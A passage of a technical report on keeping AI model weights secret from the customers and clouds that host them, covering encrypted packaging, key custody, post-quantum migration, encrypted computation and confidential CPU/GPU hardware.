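Random damage of this kind mostly breaks the model, which a platform operator could already do by switching off the machine. Changes to the beginning of the file are more dangerous because model files often start with a predictable header. An attacker who knows what part of the file contains can XOR the ciphertext so that this part decrypts to anything else of the same length. Some older model formats, such as those that use Python's pickle, can carry instructions that run when a program opens the file. By rewriting the header, an operator might run its own code inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) and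 copy the weights. AES-GCM prevents this if the loading program checks the tag before interpreting any of the data.

A tag on each chunk doesn't by itself stop someone from swapping two chunks, leaving one out or substituting one from an older release encrypted with the same key. GCM can also compute the tag over extra, unencrypted information. If the owner includes the release number, the chunk's position and the total number of chunks, a chunk in the wrong place fails the check.

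### Signing and shipping the package

The owner then lists the chunks and their hashes in a manifest and signs it. The signature is needed in addition to the tags because anyone with the data key can produce a valid tag, and that key eventually reaches every customer's protected machine. Only the owner has the private signing key. The approved software carries the matching public key, so it can reject a package made by anyone else.

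The package can take several forms. Red Hat describes the simplest, an encrypted model file that a program decrypts inside the TEE. Owners can also put the weights in an encrypted layer of a container image, the bundle of files used to start a container. NVIDIA's container design also delivers the model fully encrypted, and the customer still manages its machines with Kubernetes, a widely used program for running containers across many servers.

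The weights can also be stored in an encrypted disk volume. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system in which the customer stores the volume and the model owner gives the key and its release policy to a separate key service. The service releases the key only to the approved program with the approved start-up settings, so a customer who runs the program with different settings doesn't get the key. Once the volume is decrypted, the weights appear as an ordinary folder in protected memory, where an unmodified inference server can read them.

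Linux's usual disk encryption hides data but adds no integrity tags, so owners who store weights on disk volumes need a further layer such as dm-verity, which checks each block of a read-only disk against a list of hashes.

### Who holds the wrapping key

Cloud providers sell several kinds of key control, and each keeps out different insiders. The last row of the table assumes that the owner's HSM sends the data key only to a machine that has passed attestation.

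| Where the wrapping key is | Who decides on its use | Insider it excludes | Who could still get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud's default encryption | The cloud provider | A data-centre worker who takes a disk | Anyone with permission to read the storage; the provider |
| Customer-managed key in the cloud's KMS | The holder of the cloud account | The account holder's staff who lack permission for the key | The account's key administrators; the provider, if its controls fail |
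| External key manager | Whoever runs the manager | Cloud staff who try to use the key without a permitted request | The manager's administrators; the provider, after a permitted decryption |
| The model owner's own HSM | The model owner | The customer's administrators and the cloud's staff | The owner's own key administrators |

By default, Google Cloud encrypts everything its customers store and manages the keys itself, often with wrapping keys that several customers share. Google says that no employee has access to unencrypted customer keys. Even if that is true, a model owner cannot refuse a particular decryption.

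With a *customer-managed key*, the customer sets the permissions, sees a log of each use and can disable or destroy the key. For more protection, the customer can keep the key in a hardware security module (HSM) that meets Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. Google's software-protected keys meet Level 1. An HSM makes the key harder to steal, but anyone with permission to use the key can still use it to decrypt data.

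The term "customer-managed key" can mislead model owners, because the customer is whoever holds the cloud account. Suppose a hospital runs a licensed model in its own account and encrypts the storage with a customer-managed key. The hospital's administrators control that key and can give themselves permission to use it. The key helps the hospital keep Google or Amazon away from its patient records, but it doesn't protect the model's owner from the hospital. A customer-managed key protects the weights only if the model's owner holds the account, and then only as well as the owner protects its administrators' logins.

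Customers can also generate a key themselves and import it into the cloud's KMS. They then have their own backup, but the cloud also has a working copy. According to AWS's *Key stores*, customers are responsible for preserving their imported keys, and AWS does not offer automatic rotation for them.

An *external key manager* keeps the wrapping key outside the cloud. Google Cloud says that it never stores or caches such a key, and contacts the external manager for each request. The manager can deny a request, for example based on the reason given for it. AWS offers the same type of service but warns that, for most customers, the added delays and risk of outages will outweigh the security benefit. These drawbacks matter less for AI models than for a busy database, because an inference server needs the key when it loads the weights and can then run for weeks without requesting the key again.

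The engineer jeremylem (2026) raises a more serious objection in *AWS KMS XKS SoftHSM*. Once AWS has legitimately decrypted something with an external key, it could keep the result or the data key, and the external key manager couldn't prevent this. He recommends encrypting data before uploading it. A model owner who packages its weights as described above already does this, so the storage service never handles readable weights. But if the cloud's KMS unwraps the data key, the owner still has to trust the cloud with that key.

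Keeping the wrapping key in the owner's HSM and sending the data key straight into the TEE removes this weakness. NVIDIA also leaves the keys under the model owner's control, and Jaiswal adds that nobody can override a failed check. Of the four choices, only this one suits an owner whose main threat is the customer. The owner must also keep a key service running for every site and watch its own administrators. Requiring two people to approve any change to the release policy would make it harder for a single corrupt or hacked administrator to give away the weights.

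### One key or many

An owner with 200 customers has to decide how many data keys to use. Giving every customer the same package, as Fortanix's product does, is easiest to distribute, but every copy then has the same data key. If one customer extracts that key, it can decrypt every copy of that release, including copies stolen from other sites.

Owners can reduce this risk by wrapping the same data key separately for each customer. They can then revoke one customer's access and see in the logs which customer requested the key. But this doesn't contain a leak, because every customer's wrapping contains the same data key.

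Only a separate data key for each customer limits the damage to one site. The owner then has to encrypt the model 200 times and store about 23 TB of packages, which is affordable for a valuable model. Separate keys don't help trace a leak of the decrypted weights, though, because every package decrypts to the same numbers.

Each release should have its own data key, whatever the owner decides about customers. A key stolen from an old release then won't decrypt the new one, and two releases can't accidentally be encrypted with the same keystream.

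### Rotating and revoking keys

Companies often rotate their keys, meaning they replace them on a schedule. Google's automatic key service does this every year. AWS explains that rotating the wrapping key neither replaces the data keys nor re-encrypts the data, so it doesn't help if a data key has already leaked. Google's Spanner database re-encrypts the data key with the new wrapping key, while Google Cloud Storage uses the new key only for new files.

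After a data key leaks, the owner has to generate a new one, encrypt all 115 GB again and ship a new package. Anyone who kept the old package and has the leaked key will always be able to read the weights in that release.

Revocation is similarly limited. After an owner revokes a customer's access, the key service stops releasing the key, so the customer can't load the model again. But a machine already running the model has the decrypted weights in memory and can keep running it without another key request. Revocation also has no effect on any copy someone has made of those weights.

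An owner can at least limit how long a machine keeps running the model by having the approved software request permission every few hours and erase the weights if it gets no answer. If the customer blocks the request, the model stops. Fortanix's promise to stop a model after a deviation must also depend on something that ends the running program, because withdrawing the key alone would not stop it.

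When a contract ends, the owner can destroy that customer's wrapping key. The encrypted files left on the customer's disks are then useless unless a copy of the data key survives. Google Cloud makes a full backup of its key store every day, so an owner relying on this method should ask how long a destroyed key remains in the backups.

### How long the encryption has to last

The owner can't delete the encrypted packages on other people's disks and backup tapes. The packages may outlast the contract by decades, so the encryption has to withstand new codebreaking methods for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

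Key delivery is the weak point. AES needs the same secret key at both ends, but the software the owner ships can't safely contain it. The owner's key service and the protected machine therefore have to use public-key cryptography, which lets two parties set up a shared secret over a network that others can watch. A customer that runs the machine usually runs that network too and can record the whole exchange. If someone later breaks the public-key algorithm, the customer can recover the data key from the recording and decrypt the package it already has.

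Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later", according to a summary of US policy by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). The usual worry is that a future quantum computer could break the public-key methods now in common use. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications.

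On 2 December 2026, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that AI companies had told the US government about discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say that NIST's new post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

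Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms in their December announcements, so a model owner can't tell whether its own key delivery is affected. The sensible response is to find and replace older public-key cryptography wherever a package or its key depends on it. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a June memo to US government agencies, provides a starting list of methods vulnerable to quantum computers, including RSA and elliptic-curve key exchange. The memo is about quantum computers and predates the announcements, so it doesn't indicate what the two companies found.

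Vought tells agencies to replace key exchange in their most important systems between 2028 and 2030, and signatures in 2031. The same order makes sense for a model owner, because attackers can record a key exchange now and break it once they have the means, but they can't use a forged signature to tamper with a package that a machine has already loaded. Sellers to the US national security agencies have less time. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

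For key exchange, the main replacement is ML-KEM, one of NIST's post-quantum standards. Its security depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some of these problems. The attack is unrelated to the weaknesses in the joint statement. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, concluded that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of ML-KEM this way. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also found that the results don't break lattice-based cryptography. CIRG expects the attack to improve, and advises organisations to continue moving to post-quantum algorithms, choose the highest security level they can support and make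 each algorithm easy to replace.

CIRG also encourages hybrids, which combine methods with different mathematical foundations. In a hybrid key exchange, the two machines run an older method and ML-KEM side by side, then mix the two secrets into one key, so an attacker has to break both methods to obtain it. Vought warns that hybrids are complicated and use more resources, but the extra resources hardly matter for model weights. Even the largest version of ML-KEM adds only about 3 KB to a key exchange, and the package is 115 GB.

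The weights themselves don't need a new cipher. Vought's list contains only public-key methods, so it doesn't include AES. Anthropic researchers found a new attack on a version of AES weakened by using fewer rounds of scrambling, but *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports no effect on systems in use.

The move to post-quantum cryptography depends largely on the companies that run the key services. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all signed Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which supports a faster move but sets no dates for their products. Post-quantum support is still uneven. AWS, for instance, doesn't let customers import post-quantum signing keys into its KMS.

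Owners should switch to a hybrid key exchange before their next release, because upgrading later won't protect a release whose key exchange a customer has already recorded. How much an old recording matters depends on the model. A speech model from 2026 will probably be worth little to a thief in 2036, but weights that a hospital has adapted using patient records could still reveal something about those patients, and a model with dangerous capabilities could still be used to cause harm.

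## Computing on encrypted weights without trusted hardware

Even when an owner encrypts its package carefully, the machine that runs the model ends up with readable weights in memory, and the owner has to trust a chip maker to protect that memory. Two cryptographic methods avoid this. With homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. With secure multi-party computation, several computers calculate together, each holding a share of the weights that is meaningless on its own. Partial shielding is a compromise that requires less computation. It keeps a small part of the model in a TEE and runs the rest on an ordinary GPU, sometimes in disguised form. The two cryptographic methods are still far too slow for most services built on large models, and researchers have repeatedly broken the disguises used in partial shielding.

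### Calculating on encrypted numbers

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers. The key holder then decrypts the result and gets the answer the original numbers would have given. Recent work on language models mostly uses a scheme called CKKS, which packs tens of thousands of numbers into one encrypted block, or ciphertext, and gives approximate results.

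CKKS can only add numbers, multiply them and shift them around within a ciphertext. Programmers have to replace every other function in the model with polynomials, including the softmax that sets how much attention each word gets. A ciphertext also tolerates only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the program has to refresh it, a slow step called bootstrapping. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion weights, on one NVIDIA A100 GPU. Each of the model's 32 layers took 3.02 seconds, including 1.78 seconds of bootstrapping, so a single token took 1.61 minutes. The polynomials did little harm to accuracy on a test of recognising paraphrases, where the model scored 71.6% with them and 71.3% without.

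The unprotected model takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight. An A100 can read that much from its memory in about 8 milliseconds, which is roughly the minimum time per token when the model serves one user. The encrypted version is about 12,000 times slower. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, also reports a gap of about four orders of magnitude.

The gap is shrinking quickly. In September 2026, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen et al.) reported taking 366.4 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on one H100 GPU. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang et al.) reported 94.5 seconds for a prompt of the same length on the same type of GPU, and 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000s.

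The fastest figures come from a team at Seoul National University and the company CryptoLab. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) first reported 33 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B on eight RTX 4090 gaming GPUs. In later conference slides, Park and colleagues gave 15 seconds to the first token and 1 second for each later token on eight RTX 5090s. They save time by encrypting only the last 128 tokens of the prompt, and they call encrypting everything impractical. Without encryption, a single RTX 5090 could produce a token in about 8 milliseconds.

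### When the weights are the secret

These timings are for hiding the customer's prompt. The customer encrypts it and keeps the key, while the server works with readable weights and returns an encrypted answer. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public and state that their design doesn't protect them. The design would suit a developer that runs its own API and wants to prove that it can't read prompts. It wouldn't protect a developer whose model runs on a hospital's servers, because the hospital could read the weights.

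To hide the weights from the host, the owner has to encrypt them. The first layer then multiplies readable inputs by encrypted weights, but its output is encrypted, so every later layer has to multiply encrypted inputs by encrypted weights. Jai Hyun Park (2025), in *Ciphertext-Ciphertext Matrix Multiplication*, timed this on one thread of an ordinary processor, using square matrices with 4,096 rows, the width of Llama-3-8B's layers. The product took 1.47 seconds with both matrices readable, 17.1 seconds with one encrypted and 85.2 seconds with both encrypted. Before Park's method, multiplying two encrypted matrices of this size would have taken more than 19 hours. Cheon, Kang and Lee (2025), in *Fast Batch Matrix Multiplication in Ciphertexts*, have since published an algorithm that is 29 times as fast as Park's on matrices of 64 rows by 2,048 columns, a shape closer to that of a short prompt.

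Memory is another obstacle. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Cerium* that Llama-3-8B needs 112 TB of memory once its unencrypted weights are converted into the form CKKS uses. They cut this about a hundredfold by exploiting regularities in the converted weights. Encryption is designed to remove regularities, so encrypting the weights would probably eliminate most of that saving.

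Someone then has to decrypt the output. The hospital can't, because the key that decrypts the output also decrypts the weights. *PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system for small image-recognition networks, has the customer run the encrypted part of the model and send the results to the model owner for decryption. Before sending the results, the customer multiplies them by a random number so that the owner doesn't learn anything useful, then removes that factor after decryption. For a language model, the owner's server would have to take part in producing every token.

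This arrangement also relies on the customer's honesty. A customer could disguise the encrypted weights with a random number, send them to the owner as if they were results, and get them back decrypted. The owner sees only disguised numbers and would struggle to tell the difference. Ren and colleagues assume that both sides are "honest but curious", meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from it. That may be reasonable between two hospitals, but it excludes much of what a determined thief would do.

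Some systems save time by letting the customer decrypt the result of each linear layer and compute the non-linear functions itself. This exposes the weights more directly. If a layer multiplies its input by a secret weight, and the customer knows that 2 went in and 6 came out, the weight is 3. A real layer has millions of weights, but a customer with enough pairs of inputs and outputs can solve for them in the same way. The 2026 paper *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* claims no secrecy for the model, since a determined customer could extract it.

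### Splitting the weights between servers

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) can hide both the weights and the prompt from the servers that run the model. As *Comet* (2025) describes it, the model owner splits each weight into random-looking shares and puts the shares on different servers, and the user does the same with the input.

Suppose two servers have to multiply a weight of 7 by an input of 5. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. The owner splits 7 into two shares, 62 and 45, which add up to 107. Either share alone could belong to any number. The servers also need shares of a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and their product *c*. A program can prepare the triple before the input arrives.

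| | Actual value | Server A's share | Server B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight *w* | 7 | 62 | 45 |
| Input *x* | 5 | 81 | 24 |
| Random *a* | 3 | 50 | 53 |
| Random *b* | 2 | 19 | 83 |
| *c* = *a* × *b* | 6 | 71 | 35 |

1. Each server subtracts its share of *a* from its share of *w*, and its share of *b* from its share of *x*. The servers exchange the results and add them up, which tells both that *w* − *a* = 4 and *x* − *b* = 3. Neither server knows *a* or *b*, so these differences don't reveal the weight or the input.
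2. The product *w* × *x* equals (*a* + 4) × (*b* + 3), or *c* + 3*a* + 4*b* + 12. Each server can work out its part of this sum alone.
3. Server A gets 71 + 3 × 50 + 4 × 19 + 12 = 309, so it keeps 9. Server B gets 35 + 3 × 53 + 4 × 83 = 526, so it keeps 26.
4. The new shares, 9 and 26, add up to 35, which is 7 × 5.

Additions need no messages, and the servers can bundle the exchanges for a whole matrix product into one round. Non-linear functions are much harder because they often depend on comparisons, such as whether a number is above zero. Neither 62 nor 45 alone reveals this. The servers have to break the hidden number into bits and process them in stages, and each stage has to wait for messages from the one before.

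*GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug--Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) shows how much computation and communication this takes, even for a small model that predicts how drugs bind to proteins. When the drug, the protein and the weights are all secret, one prediction needs about 435,000 comparisons and 1,727 rounds of messages, and each server sends 481 MB. If every round takes 4 milliseconds, the delay that *FuseFSS* (2026) uses to model a wide-area network, the servers spend nearly 7 seconds waiting for messages.

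A newer technique, function secret sharing, gives each server a key prepared in advance that replaces most of the messages in a comparison. This reduces the same prediction to 90 rounds and 41.5 MB. Redesigning the model and keeping only the drug secret reduces it to 37 rounds and half a megabyte, but no longer hides the weights.

*Federated Inference* (2026) found that small neural networks ran 50 to 200 times slower than normal under CrypTen, an MPC library, even with no communication between machines. For large language models, recent surveys still cite systems from 2023. *From Models to Services* (2026) gives about 5 minutes per token for PUMA, which runs a 7-billion-weight model across three parties. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) lists PUMA at 200 seconds and BumbleBee, a two-party system, at 832 seconds.

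The owner no longer has to trust any single host, but it does have to trust the hosts not to work together, because two servers that pool their shares can recover every weight by adding them. The owner must also trust whoever prepares the Beaver triples, since someone who knows that *a* is 3 and learns that *w* − *a* is 4 can work out that the weight *w* is 7. An owner might place the shares with two rival cloud companies, but the traffic between them would then cross a slower network. The owner could also run one of the servers itself, but it would then have to supply computing power for every customer, and it might as well keep the whole model on its own servers and use MPC only to hide the customer's prompts.

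### Leaving most of the model on an ordinary GPU

Partial shielding began because TEEs on ordinary processors can hide a model but multiply matrices more slowly than a GPU. *SecureInfer* (2025) split a language model between an Intel SGX enclave and an unprotected GPU, and generated 8.44 tokens per second. It took 2.06 times as long as the GPU alone but was 4.7 times faster than running everything in the TEE.

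The simplest designs put only a few sensitive layers in the TEE, which leaves the others directly exposed, as *Amulet* (2025) points out. NNSplitter, reviewed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026), instead alters about 0.002% of the weights and keeps their correct values in the TEE. In a model with 8 billion weights, that would be about 160,000 weights, and a thief would have all the unaltered ones.

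More ambitious schemes disguise every weight sent to the GPU. ShadowNet, for example, shuffles and rescales them. If a column of weights is (2, 4), the GPU might receive (6, 12). Its result is three times too large, and the TEE, which stores the secret factor, divides it by three.

An attack called ArrowMatch defeats this by comparing the protected weights with those of a public model. Many private models are adapted from public ones, usually with only slight changes to the weights. Rescaling a column of weights from (2, 4) to (6, 12) makes it longer but doesn't change its direction. An attacker who finds a column in the public model that points in nearly the same direction, such as (2.1, 3.9), can match the two, reverse the shuffling and estimate the scale.

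The paper that introduced ArrowMatch also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which adds a mask to the weights to change their directions. The TEE then has to subtract the mask's effect from every result. With a fully random mask for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that would take nearly 17 million multiplications per token, as many as doing the original matrix multiplication inside the TEE. ArrowCloak therefore uses a "low-rank" mask, built from a few columns and rows. With eight of each, the correction takes about 66,000 multiplications. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (August 2026) broke ArrowCloak by exploiting this low-rank structure.

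Other defenses have followed ArrowMatch's logic. *MirageNet* (2026), designed for image models, mixes in decoy filters and rescales the real ones so that they no longer resemble any public model. It may resist attacks better, but every mask of this type has to be simple enough for a slow TEE to remove with little computation, and attackers can look for whatever makes it simple. An owner has good reason to wait for several serious attempts by outsiders to break a scheme before relying on it.

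*PrivDNN* makes a similar tradeoff by encrypting only the most important neurons. This takes up to 97% less running time and memory than encrypting all of them, and the model performs badly without the encrypted neurons. But the customer can read the rest of the model, and the design relies on the customer lacking the data to train a replacement.

### What an owner would be buying

The table puts these methods beside an unprotected run. The 8-millisecond figures are estimates based on the speed of one GPU's memory.

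| Method | Published time | Unprotected | Trust removed | Trust added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHE, whole prompt hidden | 97 s per token; Llama-3-8B, one A100 | About 8 ms | The customer's trust in the server's hardware and software | The mathematics of lattices |
| FHE, last 128 prompt tokens hidden | 1 s per token; Llama-2-7B, eight RTX 5090s | About 8 ms | The same, for those tokens only | The same |
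| FHE, weights hidden as well | 85.2 s for one large matrix product; one CPU thread | 1.47 s | The owner's trust in the host | The same, plus honest requests for decryption |
| MPC | 200 to 300 s per token; 7 billion weights, three parties | About 8 ms | Trust in any single host | Hosts that don't collude |
| Partial shielding | 0.12 s per token; GPU with Intel SGX | 0.06 s | Trust in the GPU and its memory | The disguise, where there is one; the maker of the TEE |

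Homomorphic encryption also leaves the host free to return a wrong answer, because it hides numbers without proving that anyone calculated with them correctly.

Companies sell homomorphic encryption for AI mainly to protect customers' data. Cornami (2025) announced a language model with the start-up DESILO that processes sensitive data while it stays encrypted, at what Cornami calls "real-world speed". Zama's *Concrete ML v1.8* helps customers adapt a language model to private data. The server runs the linear layers on encrypted inputs, and the customer's machine updates the additional weights. In these announcements, neither company offers to hide a developer's model from the company hosting it. Al Badawi and colleagues conclude that the method remains impractical for many human-facing uses, which goes against the commercial interest of their employer, Duality Technologies, which also sells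 encrypted computing.

For a chatbot, a confidential GPU is currently the clear choice. Its slowdown is measured in percent, while cryptographic methods are thousands of times slower, and most owners will accept having to trust NVIDIA. The cryptographic methods make more sense for small models that give one answer per document. You et al. ran BERT-Base, a language model often used for sorting text, in 4.94 seconds on eight H100s with the input encrypted. A bank screening a few hundred confidential contracts could accept that delay, but the model's owner would have to run the server to keep the weights secret too.

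## Building the protected environment on processors and GPUs

A confidential GPU can't protect a model by itself, because the software that fetches the weights, decrypts them and passes them to the GPU runs on the server's main processor, inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The confidential mode of NVIDIA's H100 GPU works only together with a CVM, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 study of the H100 by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University. The weights therefore pass through two protected areas, and the memory and wiring between them are unprotected.

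### The route from disk to GPU

Suppose the 115 GB model is on a hospital's disk as encrypted chunks, and the owner's key has just arrived in the CVM. The loading program decrypts the chunks in the CVM's private memory. The GPU doesn't have the owner's key and can't read that private memory, so the CVM encrypts the weights again with a key it shares with the GPU and puts them in ordinary memory. The GPU reads them over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices, then decrypts them and keeps them in a protected part of its own memory.

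Encryption covers some of this route. On the rest, the weights are readable and the hardware only controls who can reach them.

| Where the weights are | Encrypted? | What keeps others out |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's disk | Yes | The model owner's data key |
| The CVM's private memory | Yes, in the memory chips | A key made inside the processor, plus checks on who owns each page |
| The processor's caches and registers | No | Isolation inside the chip |
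| The shared buffer and the PCIe connection | Yes | Session keys known to the CVM and the GPU |
| Memory of an H100 or H200 GPU | No | A hardware firewall and the GPU's sealed package |
| Memory of an RTX PRO 6000 GPU | Yes | The GPU's own encryption |

### How the processor protects the CVM's memory

A server's memory chips are outside its processor, and an ordinary hypervisor can read all the data in them. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX encrypt a confidential virtual machine's (CVM's) data as it leaves the processor and decrypt it when it returns. The data stays unencrypted inside the processor because encrypting every access to the caches would be far too slow.

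On AMD's chips, a small separate processor generates a random key for each CVM and loads it into the memory controller (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). The hypervisor cannot read this key. The encryption also depends on the memory address, so identical weights at different addresses look different when encrypted. But writing the same value to the same address twice produces the same encrypted block, and researchers have used such repeats to work out what a CVM was doing. Newer AMD processors can hide even the encrypted data from the hypervisor, and a model owner can require this before the CVM starts.

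The processor also has to protect its registers, which may contain part of a key when the CVM pauses. Both AMD and Intel encrypt the saved registers before the hypervisor takes over.

Encryption alone doesn't stop a hypervisor from rearranging memory it can't read. The hypervisor normally decides which physical page of memory stands behind each address the CVM uses. It could swap one page for another, or put back an old copy, and the CVM would carry on with the wrong data. SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that has a 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page, or about 4 GB of entries on a server with 1 TB of memory. Suppose a malicious hypervisor tries to swap a page:

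1. At the start, the hypervisor assigns physical page X to the CVM as address A, and the CVM accepts it. The table records the owner, the address and the acceptance.
2. The hypervisor later redirects address A to page Y. To make the entry for Y match, it has to use an instruction that always clears the acceptance.
3. When the CVM next reads address A, the processor finds an unaccepted page and raises an exception.
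4. The CVM has already accepted address A once, so it knows that someone has changed the page, and it shuts down.

The last step depends on the CVM's software, because a badly written kernel that accepted the page again would let the hypervisor switch between X and Y at will.

Intel leaves less of the memory management to the hypervisor. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version of TDX, in which an Intel-signed program, the TDX Module, manages address translation for private memory. The hypervisor still chooses which pages to hand over, and the CVM still has to accept them. The processor marks each 64-byte piece of private memory with an ownership bit. Other software that tries to read it gets zeros, whereas a hypervisor on an older AMD chip gets the encrypted data. An attacker with direct access to the memory chips could change the ownership bit,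 so Intel also offers an optional cryptographic check that detects tampering.

The two designs do much the same job of keeping weights from a host administrator, and researchers have broken both. Which AMD version a cloud provides matters more in practice. AMD's original SEV encrypted memory but left saved registers readable and had no page table of the kind described above. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends SEV-SNP for NVIDIA's confidential mode but requires only SEV. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced Google's confidential G4 machines as a preview in June. These combine RTX PRO 6000 GPUs with AMD processors "leveraging AMD SEV". Google may mean the whole SEV family, but a model owner should find out before sending its key to one of these machines.

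### Starting the GPU in confidential mode

An administrator turns on confidential mode by changing a setting stored on the GPU board, and the change takes effect at the next reset. Several small processors inside the GPU then start one after another, and the GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA.

Next, NVIDIA's driver in the CVM and a control processor in the GPU carry out a standard handshake called SPDM. They agree on a master secret and derive all their other keys from it. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys on an H100. The copy engines, the circuits that move data in and out of the GPU, use 32 of these, with separate keys for each direction. The others protect commands, error reports and the erasing of memory.

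The GPU also blocks the routes an administrator would normally use to inspect it. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading all 16 MB of the H100's control area from the host, four bytes at a time. In confidential mode, 99.78% of about 4.2 million reads returned zero, and 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA leaves some controls open so the host can still manage the GPU, for example by resetting it, but has not fully documented what these fields do.

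NVIDIA's talk *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood* explains that the firewall turns most of the GPU's memory into a "compute protected region", which neither the processor nor neighbouring GPUs can read. The GPU's computing units can't read or write anything outside the region. Only the copy engines can move data across the boundary, and they have to encrypt whatever leaves. This keeps the host out, but it doesn't restrict the approved software in the CVM, which has the session keys and could retrieve the weights.

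The driver accepts no work until the CVM or its user marks the GPU as ready, which should happen only after the GPU passes attestation. When a CVM releases its GPU, a reset deletes the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before the host can access it again.

### Crossing the unprotected gap

The shared memory that the GPU can reach is called a bounce buffer. For each transfer, NVIDIA's software in the CVM encrypts a batch of weights with a session key and copies it into the buffer. A copy engine fetches the batch over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it, decrypts it and writes it into the protected region. The host can read the buffer at any time, but gets only ciphertext. NVIDIA's software treats the code that runs on the GPU in the same way and, according to NVIDIA, also signs the code and the commands.

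These transfers use AES-GCM, so they must never repeat a nonce with the same key. Each channel uses a counter that increases with each transfer, which also stops the host from replaying an old batch. According to release notes by NVIDIA (2025), transfers fail once the counter runs out. This is the right outcome, since restarting the counter with the same key could expose the weights. Changing the keys regularly prevents the counter from running out, but as of August 2025, NVIDIA didn't support this on Blackwell GPUs or in its eight-GPU mode for Hopper. In the Hopper mode, customers have to shut down the CVM and start a new one to get new keys.

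### Whether GPU memory is encrypted

Sources disagree about whether model weights are encrypted while they are in the GPU's memory. Gillin writes that VAST's DataEnclave encrypts this memory. Edgeless Systems, a company that sells confidential computing software, writes that everything inside an H100 runs in plaintext. Gu and colleagues agree that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while the GPU processes them.

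In its release notes, NVIDIA says that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory, but it does not say this about Hopper or the B200. The likely reason is that an H100's memory is stacked inside the same package as the GPU, while the RTX PRO 6000 uses separate memory chips, whose connections are easier for someone with the right equipment to tap.

On an H100, the weights are unencrypted in the GPU's memory, and a firewall isolates them. This is adequate against an administrator who attacks through software. To read the memory directly, an attacker would have to open the package and probe it while the GPU was running. Gu and colleagues consider this difficult and likely to destroy the chip, but NVIDIA doesn't promise to prevent it, and a customer who owns the machine can afford to ruin a few GPUs if the model is valuable enough. Since the H100 doesn't encrypt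 its memory, a product sheet that advertises "encrypted GPU memory" should name the GPU.

### From one GPU to a whole rack

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the 115 GB model needs at least two. NVIDIA made confidential mode for the H100 generally available in February 2024 for a GPU assigned directly to a CVM, and early versions allowed only one GPU per CVM. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, a mode that gives one CVM all eight Hopper GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, enough even for the 458 GB version of the model.

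Protected PCIe encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, but not traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted to keep it fast. Each GPU usually loads its own share of the weights through PCIe, so NVLink mainly carries intermediate results. These still need protecting because they can reveal something about the prompts, and in principle someone who recorded enough of a layer's inputs and outputs could calculate its weights. An attacker would have to tap the connections inside the server, which is unlikely in a well-guarded data centre but more plausible in a customer's own building.

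Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, removes this gap. In August 2025 NVIDIA still limited confidential mode on the B200 to one GPU per CVM. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists up to eight GPUs, with NVLink encryption, for servers with B200 or B300 GPUs. Gu and colleagues describe how an encrypted transfer between GPUs can work. The sending GPU encrypts its data and places it in a small unprotected part of its own memory. The receiving GPU then copies the encrypted data and decrypts it inside its own protected region.

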